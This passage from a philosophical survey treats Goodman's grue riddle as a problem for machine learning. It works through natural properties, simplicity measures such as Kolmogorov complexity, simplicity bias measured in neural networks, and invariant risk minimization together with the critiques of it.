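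Lewis's account avoids emptiness in another way, because his natural properties have other roles. They are the properties that physics identifies and that make things alike, so it would be informative to learn that they are also the ones that support induction. But Dorr and Hawthorne observe that Lewis says little about how that connection should work. They reject the proposal that a reasonable learner begins with a natural assignment of probabilities. Treating every coin toss as fair and independent is a natural enough assignment, but someone who starts with it will still give heads a probability of one half after a thousand heads in a row. Sterkenburg and Grünwald found the same defect in the equal weighting behind the no-free-lunch theorems. Dorr and Hawthorne suggest that a learner could instead average many assignments, giving more weight to the more natural ones, but then there is no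 obvious reason to expect that only natural properties will be projectible.

Brian Weatherson argues that high naturalness is neither necessary nor sufficient for projectibility. Green is highly projectible but not very natural by Lewis's standard. Being an electron is very natural, but what we observe of some electrons supports a claim about all of them only if we also have reason to think that electrons form a natural class. Dorr and Hawthorne think his notion of projectibility is too simple, but the electron example still raises a difficulty for learners, who cannot use a property's naturalness without some sign of it.

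One possible sign that a category is natural is that different peoples recognise it. Slater and Borghini, in *Introduction*, discuss a biologist's report that people in the mountains of New Guinea recognise the same species as Western scientists. They suggest that such agreement, combined with the categories' usefulness in inference and explanation, is a compelling reason to think that the kinds are real. Usefulness is probably the stronger evidence, because villagers and biologists have the same kind of eyes and might agree for that reason alone.

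Dorr and Hawthorne also ask whether any single ranking of properties could do everything that Lewis wanted. They list eleven claims that he made about naturalness and look for combinations that may not be jointly true. Mass provides their clearest case. Lewis held that things without parts are exact copies if they share all their perfectly natural properties. Two such things with different masses are not copies, so some perfectly natural property must distinguish them, and it seems that any positive number of grams is a possible mass. The obvious response is to count every exact mass, such as 4.183748 grams, as perfectly natural. This causes trouble for three of Lewis's other claims:

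- Perfectly natural properties are supposed to be independent, but having one exact mass rules out having any other.
- A difference in a natural property is supposed to make things unlike, but a millionth of a gram makes almost no difference.
- Laws are supposed to be short when stated in natural terms, but a law about mass would need a separate clause for each of infinitely many masses.

Dorr and Hawthorne do not endorse these doubts but present them as the questions that believers and sceptics should debate. Other philosophers go further. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* modifies Lewis's accounts so that they no longer need perfectly natural properties. *Is Naturalness Natural?* argues that being perfectly natural is not itself a very natural property, which is awkward for anyone who thinks good explanations use only natural properties. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, sides with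 Goodman and holds that there are only "relevant" kinds, many of them habitual or devised for some new purpose.

### Induction without natural properties

A weaker distinction than Lewis's may be enough to exclude grue. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, ask which predicates we can project reliably under ideal conditions. They assume that we draw the sample at random and that drawing it does not change the objects' *intrinsic* properties, which are those a thing has independently of its relations to other things. Green is intrinsic, but grue is not, because it depends on whether somebody has examined the thing.

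Their simulations draw 100 objects from a population of 10,000 and compare the share of the sample that has some property with the share of the population that has it. For an ordinary property, the average error is largest when half the population has it, at just under 0.04. They then define a grue-like twin, which applies to sampled things that have the property and to unsampled things that lack it. If all 10,000 objects are green, everything in the sample has the twin property, but only 100 of the 10,000 objects do, so projecting the twin from the sample gives an error of 0.99.

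The result depends on which property stays fixed while the sample varies, and Thorn and Schurz acknowledge that they could have programmed the reverse. A speaker of the grue language might insist that grue is the intrinsic property. Thorn and Schurz reply that whether a property is intrinsic does not depend on the speaker, so this speaker is factually mistaken. Their evidence is common sense and established science, which themselves rest on induction. They accept this dependence on induction because they are not trying to refute scepticism.

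Thorn and Schurz also apply their approach to learners with unusual senses. They imagine Tamara, whose only colour sense is a grue detector. She finds that every emerald in her sample is grue, then learns the date and works out that they are all green. Her evidence for green depends on the date, unlike her evidence for grue, so a criterion like Roberts's, based on how the evidence arrives, would favour grue. Thorn and Schurz think she should project green anyway. By that standard, the small network with the grue coding projected the wrong predicate, although it handled its inputs exactly as the other network did.

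This does not require the projected property to be natural. Suppose someone lists 5,000 of the 10,000 objects, chosen by lot, before anyone takes a sample. The listed objects may have nothing else in common, but their share of a random sample of 100 will still differ from one half by no more than 0.04 on average. Thorn and Schurz conclude that we can reliably project even highly gerrymandered properties, provided membership does not depend on the sample.

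They still find a use for natural properties when samples are small. In a second simulation, each population has a million objects with four measurable qualities, scattered around eight prototypes that stand for natural kinds. The simulation sorts a random sample into eight categories in two ways. One divides the range of the first quality into eight equal slices and ignores the other three qualities. The other groups objects that are close together in all four into clusters. When the sample is small, the proportions in the clusters match the population slightly better than the proportions in the slices do, but this advantage fades as the sample grows.

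The clusters' advantage over the slices has to fade as the sample grows. For any eight categories fixed in advance, the average error is at most about 0.26 divided by the square root of the sample size, which is 0.05 for 25 objects, 0.026 for 100 and 0.0026 for 10,000. Clusters cannot improve on the slices by more than the slices' whole error, so at 10,000 objects the improvement is at most about 0.0026.

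The simulation assumes that the world contains clusters, so it can show only that natural categories help if they exist. It also measures closeness along four qualities that the programmers chose. With other qualities, as with the grue coding, different things would be close together.

### Learners with very large samples

A network has to classify individual cases, which is harder than estimating shares. Suppose a class consists of 50 unrelated kinds, all equally common, and a learner recognises a new member only if it has already met one of the same kind. After n examples, its chance of recognising the next member is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 40 per cent for 25 examples, 87 per cent for 100 and practically 100 per cent for 1,000. If the class were a single natural kind, one example would be enough. A learner with millions of examples therefore loses almost no accuracy by using a gerrymandered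 predicate, as long as new cases come from the same 50 kinds.

Even with a large sample, a learner needs some standard of likeness to match each new thing to an old one. Thorn and Schurz discuss a device that assigns 0 or 1 to every whole number from 0 to 1,000,000. Some function fits a random sample of 1,000 results perfectly, but so does a rival that gives the opposite answer for every number outside the sample, as in the no-free-lunch proof. Under their rules, neither function is projectible unless we already have reason to expect the device to compute one sort of function rather than another.

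If a network does well on new examples from the source of its training data, this is weak evidence that it has learned a natural property. It could do equally well with a patchwork, perhaps one made of the features humans cannot see that *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* discusses. The naturalness view more distinctively predicts that success on new kinds of case should go with natural features. A network that has learned a patchwork has no basis for classifying a new kind of case, whereas one that has learned a property the new kind shares with the old ones can classify it correctly.

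The prediction would be worthless if we called a feature natural only after seeing that it carried over. Boyd's account allows a fair test, because we can often investigate a mechanism beforehand. Suppose one network recognises emeralds by the light that chromium absorbs, and another by the velvet trays on which jewellers photograph them. We can predict that only the first will recognise an emerald still in the rock, and then test both on a photograph of one.

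## The view that simplicity decides, and the simplicity bias measured in networks

Many scientists would answer Goodman with Occam's razor rather than natural properties. They would say that we should take the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, and that "All emeralds are green" is simpler than "All emeralds are grue". Goodman objected that simplicity depends on the language. Since the 1960s, however, mathematicians have had a measure of simplicity that depends much less on the language, and researchers have more recently found that neural networks tend to settle on simple rules even when nobody designs them to. If simplicity is an objective standard and networks already follow it, the riddle might be solved for networks.

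### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. *Law without law* (Müller 2019) compares a string of a million zeros, the first million binary digits of π, and the results of a thousand coin tosses. The coin tosses make by far the shortest string, but they probably have the highest Kolmogorov complexity, since a program that outputs them has to list every result.

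Most strings, like the coin tosses, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program that saves more than ten bits. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so in practice researchers estimate it by compression.

A string's complexity depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every string. Suppose Ann and Bob use different languages, each able to express any computation. Ann can write an interpreter, a program in her language that runs programs in Bob's. If she puts it in front of Bob's shortest program for a string, she has a program for the same string, so her shortest program is longer than his by at most the length of the interpreter. The same holds the other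 way round. If each interpreter takes ten thousand bits and the string has a complexity of a billion bits, the choice of language hardly matters.

The hypotheses about emeralds are short, though, so the constant can change which one is simpler. Suppose, with invented figures, that "All emeralds are green" takes 20 bits in a language with words for green and blue, while "All emeralds are grue" takes 60 because it has to spell out both colours and the date. In a language with words for grue and bleen, the lengths are swapped. Each length changes by 40 bits, which is consistent with the theorem if the constant is at least 40, but the ranking is reversed.

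We can predict with this measure by giving every hypothesis a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its length in bits, and dropping hypotheses that the evidence contradicts. In the first language, green starts with 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times the weight of grue, and in the second, grue has the same advantage over green. Emeralds examined before t contradict neither hypothesis, so examining more of them doesn't change the ratio.

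The theorem does limit the number of mistakes. Suppose a learner always makes the prediction backed by most of the remaining weight. Each mistake then removes at least half of the remaining weight. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start (if no program is the beginning of another), and the true hypothesis keeps its 2⁻⁶⁰ throughout, so the learner can make at most 60 mistakes. Someone who thinks in terms of grue will therefore recover after t. But the limit doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen, so it doesn't answer Goodman's question, which was about the next emerald.

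Müller meets the same difficulty in a theory that tries to derive physics from the probability that a computer running a random program will output a given string. He notes that one can give the next bit almost any probability by choosing a suitable computer. No choice of computer is the correct one, a problem he connects to Goodman's riddle, so his theory keeps only the predictions that are the same for all of them, which excludes the colour of the first emerald after t.

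### Large problems and small ones

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies to the riddle by considering how much longer the descriptions of hypotheses become as the learning problems they solve get larger. Replacing "green" with "grue" in the vocabulary might make each description ten times as long. If the language allows definitions, the replacement adds only a fixed amount, since a speaker can define green once and then reuse the word. Neither change affects whether the length grows moderately or explosively with the size of the problem, so he calls grue a "small-n effect". A real difference in what two languages can express does matter. To someone who has never heard of differential equations, Newton's mechanics would be an enormous table of results, no neater than the old astronomy of circles upon circles.

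This is a good reason not to worry about vocabulary in general, but it doesn't favour green. Once the speaker of the grue language has defined green, "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" are equally short, so their length doesn't help predict the next emerald. Aaronson agrees that vocabulary could matter for that prediction. He thinks the remaining problem, why green goes with "the grain of the world" and grue against it, is about the world and that analysing language won't solve it.

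He also explains why short hypotheses deserve any credit. Suppose a learner considers only hypotheses shorter than 20 bits, of which there are about a million. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong about at least 5 per cent of cases. A particular bad hypothesis fits m random examples with probability at most 0.95ᵐ, so the chance that any bad one fits them all is at most 2²⁰ × 0.95ᵐ. This bound falls below 1 per cent at 361 examples. If the learner allowed hypotheses of any length, there would be so many that some bad ones would fit by luck.

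The argument works equally well in the grue language, because it depends only on the number of candidates. It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples, which Aaronson considers its most serious drawback. Green and grue agree about every emerald examined before t, so a learner who projects grue makes no errors on cases from that source. The theorem therefore supports short hypotheses only where the choice between green and grue makes no difference.

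### Restricting the language to what we can measure

Luigi Scorzato, in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, starts from a more extreme version of the language problem. For any theory, however complicated, we can define a quantity Ξ that equals zero exactly when all the theory's laws hold. The theory can then be written as "Ξ = 0", and no theory could be shorter. Since this works for every theory, a measure of simplicity that allows all logically equivalent reformulations is useless. He therefore also requires a reformulation to preserve what we can measure and how precisely.

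His main assumption is that a single direct measurement gives a central value with a *convex* region of uncertainty around it. A convex region includes everything between any two of its points. A thermometer can show 20 degrees, give or take one, but it makes no sense to report a single reading as "either 19 to 21 degrees or 29 to 31".

Suppose a jeweller first examines a green emerald very close to time t, using an instrument that measures colour and a slightly inaccurate clock. In terms of colour and time, her result is a single region covering a narrow range of green and a short interval that includes t. In terms of grue and bleen, the region splits in two, because the stone is grue if she examined it just before t and bleen if just after. A single region covering both parts would include blue stones, which her colour measurement rules out, and reporting only one part would overstate the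 precision of her clock.

Scorzato argues that we are free to choose which words are basic but not which quantities we can measure. Someone could try to build an instrument that detects grue directly, but he says an accurate one would need new laws of physics and at least one new measurable quantity. The grue theory would also have to keep the ordinary quantities, since some things remain green after t even on that theory, so it would be longer than its rival. He defines the *epistemic complexity* of a theory as the length of its assumptions in the shortest formulation that is logically equivalent to it and lets us measure the same things. He prefers one theory to another if it is better in either accuracy or epistemic complexity and no worse in the other.

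Grue is also hard to use in practice, because after t nobody can tell whether a green emerald in a drawer is grue unless someone recorded when it was first examined. Scorzato makes the same point with a joke conspiracy theory on which the German city of Bielefeld doesn't exist and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer could coin a word for everyone except those supposed residents, and the claim that people in this group rarely lie would then be as short as the ordinary assumption that people rarely lie. But scientists who used the new word throughout their work would have to ask in every survey whether the respondent had lived in Bielefeld.

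The idea of convexity comes from Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed in 1990 that natural properties correspond to convex regions in a space of qualities such as colour. Scorzato thinks this test of projectibility is too strict, because physics relies on quantities that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark. He also thinks it is too lenient, because a crude law with a long list of exceptions can be stated entirely in terms of convex properties. He therefore applies convexity only to direct measurements and uses length to judge the rest.

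Scorzato doesn't claim that shorter theories are more likely to be true. He says his rule accurately describes which theories scientists keep, and he challenges critics to find a case of clear scientific consensus that it gets wrong. The asymmetry between green and grue seems real, but we know about it only from established physics, which describes what instruments can do. Someone who doubts that colours will behave as usual after t can also doubt the physics. Scorzato would call this Hume's problem and set it aside.

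Scorzato's rule has one advantage over Roberts's criterion, which depends on how the evidence reaches the learner. A network that receives the product of colour and time has no information about whether one instrument or two supplied it. The engineer does know, and Scorzato's rule gives them a reason to feed in colour and time separately.

### Measuring the preference in networks

We can ask which rules a neural network tends to compute, instead of how long a description of each rule would be. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied this question without any training in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network took seven inputs and gave one output, all of them 0 or 1. Between the inputs and the output were two layers of 40 units with the ReLU activation function, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a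 negative one into zero.

1. Choose all the network's weights at random.
2. Run it on all 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and write the outputs in a row, which gives a string of 128 bits. This string is the function that the network computes.
3. Repeat many times with new weights (up to ten billion times) and count how often each function appears.
4. Estimate the complexity of each function by compressing its string. The main estimate was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a string keeps repeating patterns that have already occurred in it.

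There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and this network can compute almost all of them. In ten billion draws, some functions came up again and again, although there would almost certainly have been no repeats if every function were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed a formula in which the most common function has a probability of about 1 per cent, the second most common has half that probability, the third has one third of the first's, and so on. If the formula holds for all the functions, the most likely is about 10³⁹ times as likely as the least likely.

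The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the results with a general bound on the probability that a random choice of weights produces the function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. When a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on a function's probability. The bound prevents complex functions from being common, though simple ones can still be rare. It also shows what form any bias in a network must take, but the evidence that such a bias exists came from the experiment.

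Drawing the weights from other distributions made very little difference to the result. Other measures of complexity, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, also correlated with probability. A larger network that labelled a thousand photographs showed a similar pattern.

### Weakening the bias

These results left open whether the bias is the reason that trained networks predict well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the bias and measuring how well the networks predicted. They used networks with ten layers of 40 units and a different activation function, tanh, which squeezes any sum into the range from −1 to 1. With tanh, larger starting weights push the network into a chaotic state, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias towards simple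 functions weakens. Their main comparison was between starting weights with standard deviations of 1 and 8.

For a series of target functions of increasing complexity, they trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors on them, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. 2⁶⁴ functions fit the 64 training examples perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. The network with the strong bias predicted much better than the one with the weak bias on simple targets, but both did poorly on very complex ones.

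Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weak bias makes the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. It still fails because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function of any level of complexity. If the probability falls only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), the total for each level is proportional to 2^(K/2). The functions of complexity 100 are then together 2⁴⁰ times more likely than those of complexity 20, although each one is far less likely. Mingard and colleagues found that the two factors nearly cancelled in the strongly biased network, while the weakly biased one mostly produced complex functions, and training could not correct this.

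The researchers found the same pattern when they discarded every solution above a chosen level of complexity and raised that level step by step. The learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the data made steadily more errors as that level rose, while the strongly biased network's errors hardly changed because it rarely used the complex functions.

How likely a network is to compute a function before training also predicts what it will learn. Multiplying the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by a measure of how well functions at that level fit the data closely matched the results of gradient descent. On this picture, training rules out the functions that disagree with the examples, and the network's chance of learning each remaining function is roughly proportional to that function's probability before training. If so, the simplicity bias decides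 between green and grue, since the examples fit both.

An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), includes tests on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 small colour photographs. Larger starting weights and more layers, both of which weaken the bias, again led to worse predictions on new images. The advantage of the strong bias shrank when the researchers made the task more complex by corrupting a quarter or half of the digit labels. They could not calculate all the probabilities for networks of this size, so they argue from similarity to the small networks.

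### Why the bias suits real data

A preference for simple functions helps only if the functions we want to learn are simple. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that they usually are. Almost all the labellings that the no-free-lunch theorems average over are close to maximum complexity, but such labellings are extremely uncommon in practice. Real learning problems share much structure, and the biases of neural networks match it well. If the data have simple labellings, a preference for simplicity is enough to learn them. The theorems may therefore place little restriction on machine learning in practice.

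The fact that most data are compressible answers the worry that learning needs a different bias for every problem. It doesn't settle the choice between green and grue, because both labellings are simple. In any language that can mention colour and time, grue needs only a slightly longer program, and a world of grue emeralds would still be highly compressible. The compressibility of most data is therefore strong evidence against patternless labellings but hardly any evidence against grue.

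### Whether the bias gives a non-arbitrary standard

The measured bias has a better claim to being objective than anyone's feeling about what is simple, because it appears under several measures of complexity, in networks of different designs, and before any training. Networks with a stronger bias also make better predictions on real images. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of neural networks across the sciences means that their biases reflect "something deep about the structure of the natural world".

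But the bias operates on the inputs a network receives, and those depend on how someone coded them. If one of the seven input bits gives an object's colour and another gives whether someone examined it before t, the function for "green" just copies the colour bit, while the function for "grue" also needs the time bit. Copying is simpler, so a network that has seen only objects examined before t will probably project green. If the designer replaces the colour bit with one for grue or bleen, as in the earlier example of two codings, copying that bit gives grue instead.

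Any function that gives 1 for exactly half of the 128 inputs, as about one function in fourteen does, becomes a simple copying function if the designer reassigns the strings to objects in the right way. This is true even of patternless functions. A defender of simplicity can answer that the designer has only moved the complexity into the coding. Specifying an arbitrary reassignment of 128 strings takes about 716 bits, far more than the 128 needed to write out the function, so a fair measure of complexity would include the coding. This is a good answer for patternless functions. But a single operation turns the green coding into the grue one, and the same operation turns it back, so counting it will favour whichever coding we start from.

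The simplicity bias depends on a network's design as well as on the coding. Mingard and colleagues found that the size of the starting weights barely changes the bias with ReLU but changes it a great deal with tanh. Engineers avoid chaotic networks because they predict badly, so the bias is probably common in working networks partly because engineers dropped designs without it. Like natural selection in Quine's account, this process cannot have removed a network that will go wrong only at t.

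Even if everyone agreed on the coding and the design, the simplest function that fits would not always be the right one. In the experiments on seven inputs, the strongly biased network typically settled on a function simpler than the target. A physicist whose instruments recorded only slow objects would have the same problem, because Newton's mechanics and Einstein's special relativity give practically the same results at speeds far below that of light, and a preference for simplicity would favour Newton's. Mingard and colleagues also warn that too strong a bias makes complex functions hard to find, citing a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues on the pitfalls of simplicity bias.

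*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* goes further and recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. Evolution took millions of years to produce vision, so a trivial method that seems to achieve it is probably using a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not when conditions change. To check for shortcuts, the paper proposes training a deliberately small network on the same data. If a network that should be too weak for the task does well, the data probably contain a shortcut. This check assumes we already know the task is hard, which we can't learn from the training examples.

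A preference for simplicity is most likely to favour the wrong predicate when the right one is complicated. It would count against "grong", which depends on whether an act was in the training data. But it could also favour "injures a human being" over "wrong", because injury is easier to define.

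## The view that projectible features are those that hold across environments

A preference for simple rules can select "injures a human being" when the right predicate is "wrong". Another way to choose between predicates that fit the same labels is to collect examples under several conditions and keep the predicates whose relation to the label stays the same. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need for this with a network that learns to tell cows from camels. In its training images, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels stand in deserts, so the network can do well by classifying green landscapes as cows, but it then fails on a cow on a beach.

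Suppose that 80 per cent of the cows photographed in one country are standing on grass, and 90 per cent in another. The difference suggests that grass is not part of what makes something a cow. Each country's photographs form an *environment*, a set of data gathered under one set of conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past, which is close to what Goodman meant by unprojectible. They add that researchers usually discard the information needed to detect such correlations. For example, different people wrote the digits in MNIST, a standard image collection, but its compilers shuffled their digits together, which hides what is stable from one writer to the next.

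### Stable predictions from causes

Causation gives the best reason to expect some relations to stay the same across environments. Suppose water and fertiliser are the only direct causes of a plant's height. Among plants with the same water and fertiliser, the range of heights should be the same in a greenhouse as in a field, unless somebody changes their height directly, for example by pruning. The length of a plant's shadow also predicts its height, but that relation changes with the time of day.

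Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this into a procedure for finding causes:

1. List every possible set of candidate variables, including the empty set.
2. Test whether each set predicts the target in the same way in all environments.
3. Report only the variables that belong to every set that passes.

If the test wrongly rejects a correct set at most 5 per cent of the time, then with a probability of at least 95 per cent the set of true causes passes and the report contains only true causes. In data from gene-knockout experiments, for instance, one gene's activity varied more in the altered cells than in the unaltered ones. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers took a second gene's activity into account, so the second gene remained a possible cause of the first gene's activity.

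With only one environment there is nothing to compare, so even the empty set of features passes the invariance test, and the procedure identifies no causes. Adding environments can lengthen the list of causes it identifies but never shorten it.

### Invariant risk minimization

The method of Peters and colleagues selects from a list of variables given in advance. In a photograph, the variables are thousands of pixels, none of which individually causes anything of interest, so Arjovsky and colleagues wanted the network to construct the stable features itself.

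"Invariant Risk Minimization" explains its aim with three quantities. X₁ is a cause of Y, and Y equals X₁ plus random noise. X₂ is an effect of Y, and equals Y plus noise with a variance of 1. X₁ and the noise in Y each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in both environments. Adding X₂ makes the predictions more accurate, but the best formula changes from 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ in the first environment to 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ in the second. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the data, so it will produce a model that relies mostly on X₂. If an experimenter then sets X₂ to a million, the model will predict a value close to a million whatever Y is.

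*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) divides a network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Write Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) for the average loss in environment e. The objective is:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where for every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w.

Ordinary training minimises the same sum without the condition, which requires features for which the same final step is best in every environment. X₂ fails this condition because the best way to use it depends on the environment.

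Checking the condition exactly would mean training a separate classifier for each environment every time Φ changes. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues fix the final classifier as multiplication by w = 1 and add a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

A slope of zero means that scaling all of the network's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets the weight given to stability relative to accuracy.

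### The coloured digits

To test the method, Arjovsky and colleagues gave images of the digits 0 to 4 one label and images of 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. A digit's shape therefore predicts its label 75 per cent of the time in every environment. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that the colour matched the label in 80 per cent of the images in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test environment.

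| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible use of shape alone | 75 | 75 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

The network trained in the ordinary way relied mostly on colour and did far worse than guessing once the colours were reversed. The network trained with IRM came within about six percentage points of the accuracy of one that never saw colour, although its training did not specify which feature to ignore.

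With the usual logarithmic loss, a rule that uses only colour, with confidence that matches its average accuracy of 85 per cent, has a total loss of 0.845 over the two training environments. The best rule that uses only shape has a loss of 1.125, so ordinary training favours the colour rule. The colour rule is slightly overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other, which gives slopes of 0.087 and −0.087, while the shape rule has a slope of zero in both. The squares of the colour rule's slopes add up to 0.015, so the penalty makes shape the better choice when λ is above about 19.

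### Setbacks

A developer has to choose λ without seeing the test environment, since it stands for conditions nobody has met yet. The obvious method, picking the λ that gives the highest accuracy on more images like the training images, would turn the penalty off, because the colour rule does better on those images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both helped to invent IRM, argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a method of this kind is incomplete until it comes with a way to choose its settings. They compared nine methods on seven datasets, using three ways of choosing the settings, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best methods on all seven.

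*DomainBed*, the test suite they built, includes the coloured digits. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports DomainBed results in which ordinary training scored 21.1 per cent on the reversed colours and IRM scored 21.5. Twelve other methods scored between 20.3 and 27.6, but the paper's own method scored 59.9. The improvement from 17.1 to 66.9 in the original experiment therefore depended heavily on how the researchers set up and tuned the networks.

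*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) also describes gaps in the theory. It analyses a model in which some hidden features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that varies with the environment, assuming unlimited data from each environment. If the observations are a linear mixture of the hidden features, IRM finds the right rule only when there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, its solution relies on varying features, and a rule that uses only those features can have a lower training loss than the correct one. The coloured digits have one varying feature and two training environments, but a photograph may have thousands of varying features, and researchers rarely have thousands of environments.

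Their result for non-linear mixtures is worse. They constructed a rule that nearly minimises the IRM objective and is almost identical to the correct rule on the training data. In an environment sufficiently unlike the training ones, it behaves like the rule that ordinary training would learn, and its accuracy is close to zero if the varying correlations reverse there. The rule resembles grue because it closely matches the correct rule on the observed cases but departs from it elsewhere.

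Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that the practical penalty checks only whether rescaling the outputs would help, so an unstable rule may pass. They left open how often this happens. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) describes the evidence that IRM beats ordinary training as limited, citing Rosenfeld and colleagues, his own work with Gulrajani, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021).

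### One set of images, two divisions

IRM also needs someone to divide the data into environments. Several research groups tried to automate this, but Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that doing so is impossible without further assumptions. Their counterexample uses the proportions of the coloured digits. Suppose 10,000 training images, half from each environment, are sorted by whether shape and colour agree with the label. The table shows two ways to divide these images into two environments.

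| Images | Total | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both agree with label | 6,375 | 3,000 | 3,375 | 3,400 | 2,975 |
| Only shape agrees | 1,125 | 750 | 375 | 600 | 525 |
| Only colour agrees | 2,125 | 1,000 | 1,125 | 850 | 1,275 |
| Neither agrees | 375 | 250 | 125 | 150 | 225 |
| Accuracy of shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy of colour | 85% | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

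Shape is the stable feature if the images are divided into A and B, as in the original experiment, but colour is stable if they are divided into C and D. The totals alone therefore don't show which feature to project. Lin and colleagues prove that the same difficulty arises for any data of this general kind, because another process with different stable features would have produced the same data.

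They also built the dataset in which colour is stable and shape reverses at test. EIIL, which infers the environments from the behaviour of an ordinary trained model, scored 67.2 per cent on the original test and 17.8 per cent on the new one. IRM, given the correct environments, scored 66.4 and 84.7 per cent. This is better evidence for IRM than the original experiment, because IRM relied on shape in one case and colour in the other.

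Partial information about the environments can help. Lin and colleagues trained networks to recognise smiling in photographs of celebrities, using training data that linked smiling with gender. In the worst test condition, ordinary training reached 47.6 per cent accuracy, and IRM with the photographs divided by gender reached 75.0 per cent. Lin and colleagues' own method, which did not receive the gender labels, reached 47.6 per cent with one other annotation, such as whether the person looked young, and 67.3 per cent with seven.

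Later work has refined the conditions, but it still needs the data to be divided into environments. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still states that IRM recovers the causal features, provided the environments are diverse enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues show how demanding that condition is. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) describes a 2024 method that needs less data, but it applies to linear models and assumes that a stable relation exists. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng et al. (2026) construct their environments as sets of reasoning problems with the same logical structure. This is probably the most promising change, since logic gives an independent account of which problems are alike.

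### Where grue returns

Suppose jewellers in Bogotá, Antwerp and Jaipur examine emeralds before t, and we treat each city as an environment. Every emerald they examine is both green and grue, so both predicates are stable across the cities, and adding more cities would not change this. Lin and colleagues make the general point that a spurious feature that stays stable under every available division into environments cannot be distinguished from a truly invariant one.

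Only an environment after t would separate green from grue. We could give a network an artificial example of an emerald dated after t, but someone would have to label it, and anyone who labels it green has already decided to project green.

Testing in more environments excludes some rival predicates. If we suspect that emeralds look green only under jewellers' lamps, we can examine some in daylight. But nobody checks whether their colour depends on the number of letters in the jeweller's name, and for every factor that the environments hold fixed, we can define a predicate that changes when that factor does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about methods like IRM, which will treat a spurious feature as stable if the environments don't vary the right factors. When we vary the lighting and ignore the jeweller's name, we are judging which differences matter, and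 this is much the same judgment that led us to prefer green to grue.

Environments can be gerrymandered, just as predicates can. A defender of the original division of the digits might object that C and D are artificial because one could produce them only by sorting the finished images by label. Peters and colleagues forbid that kind of sorting, since they allow researchers to divide data only by a variable known not to be an effect of the target, for instance because it came earlier. But sorting the finished images into A and B would require the labels too. A and B are legitimate because Arjovsky and colleagues fixed the environments before they coloured the digits, a fact about the images' history that the images and labels alone would not reveal.

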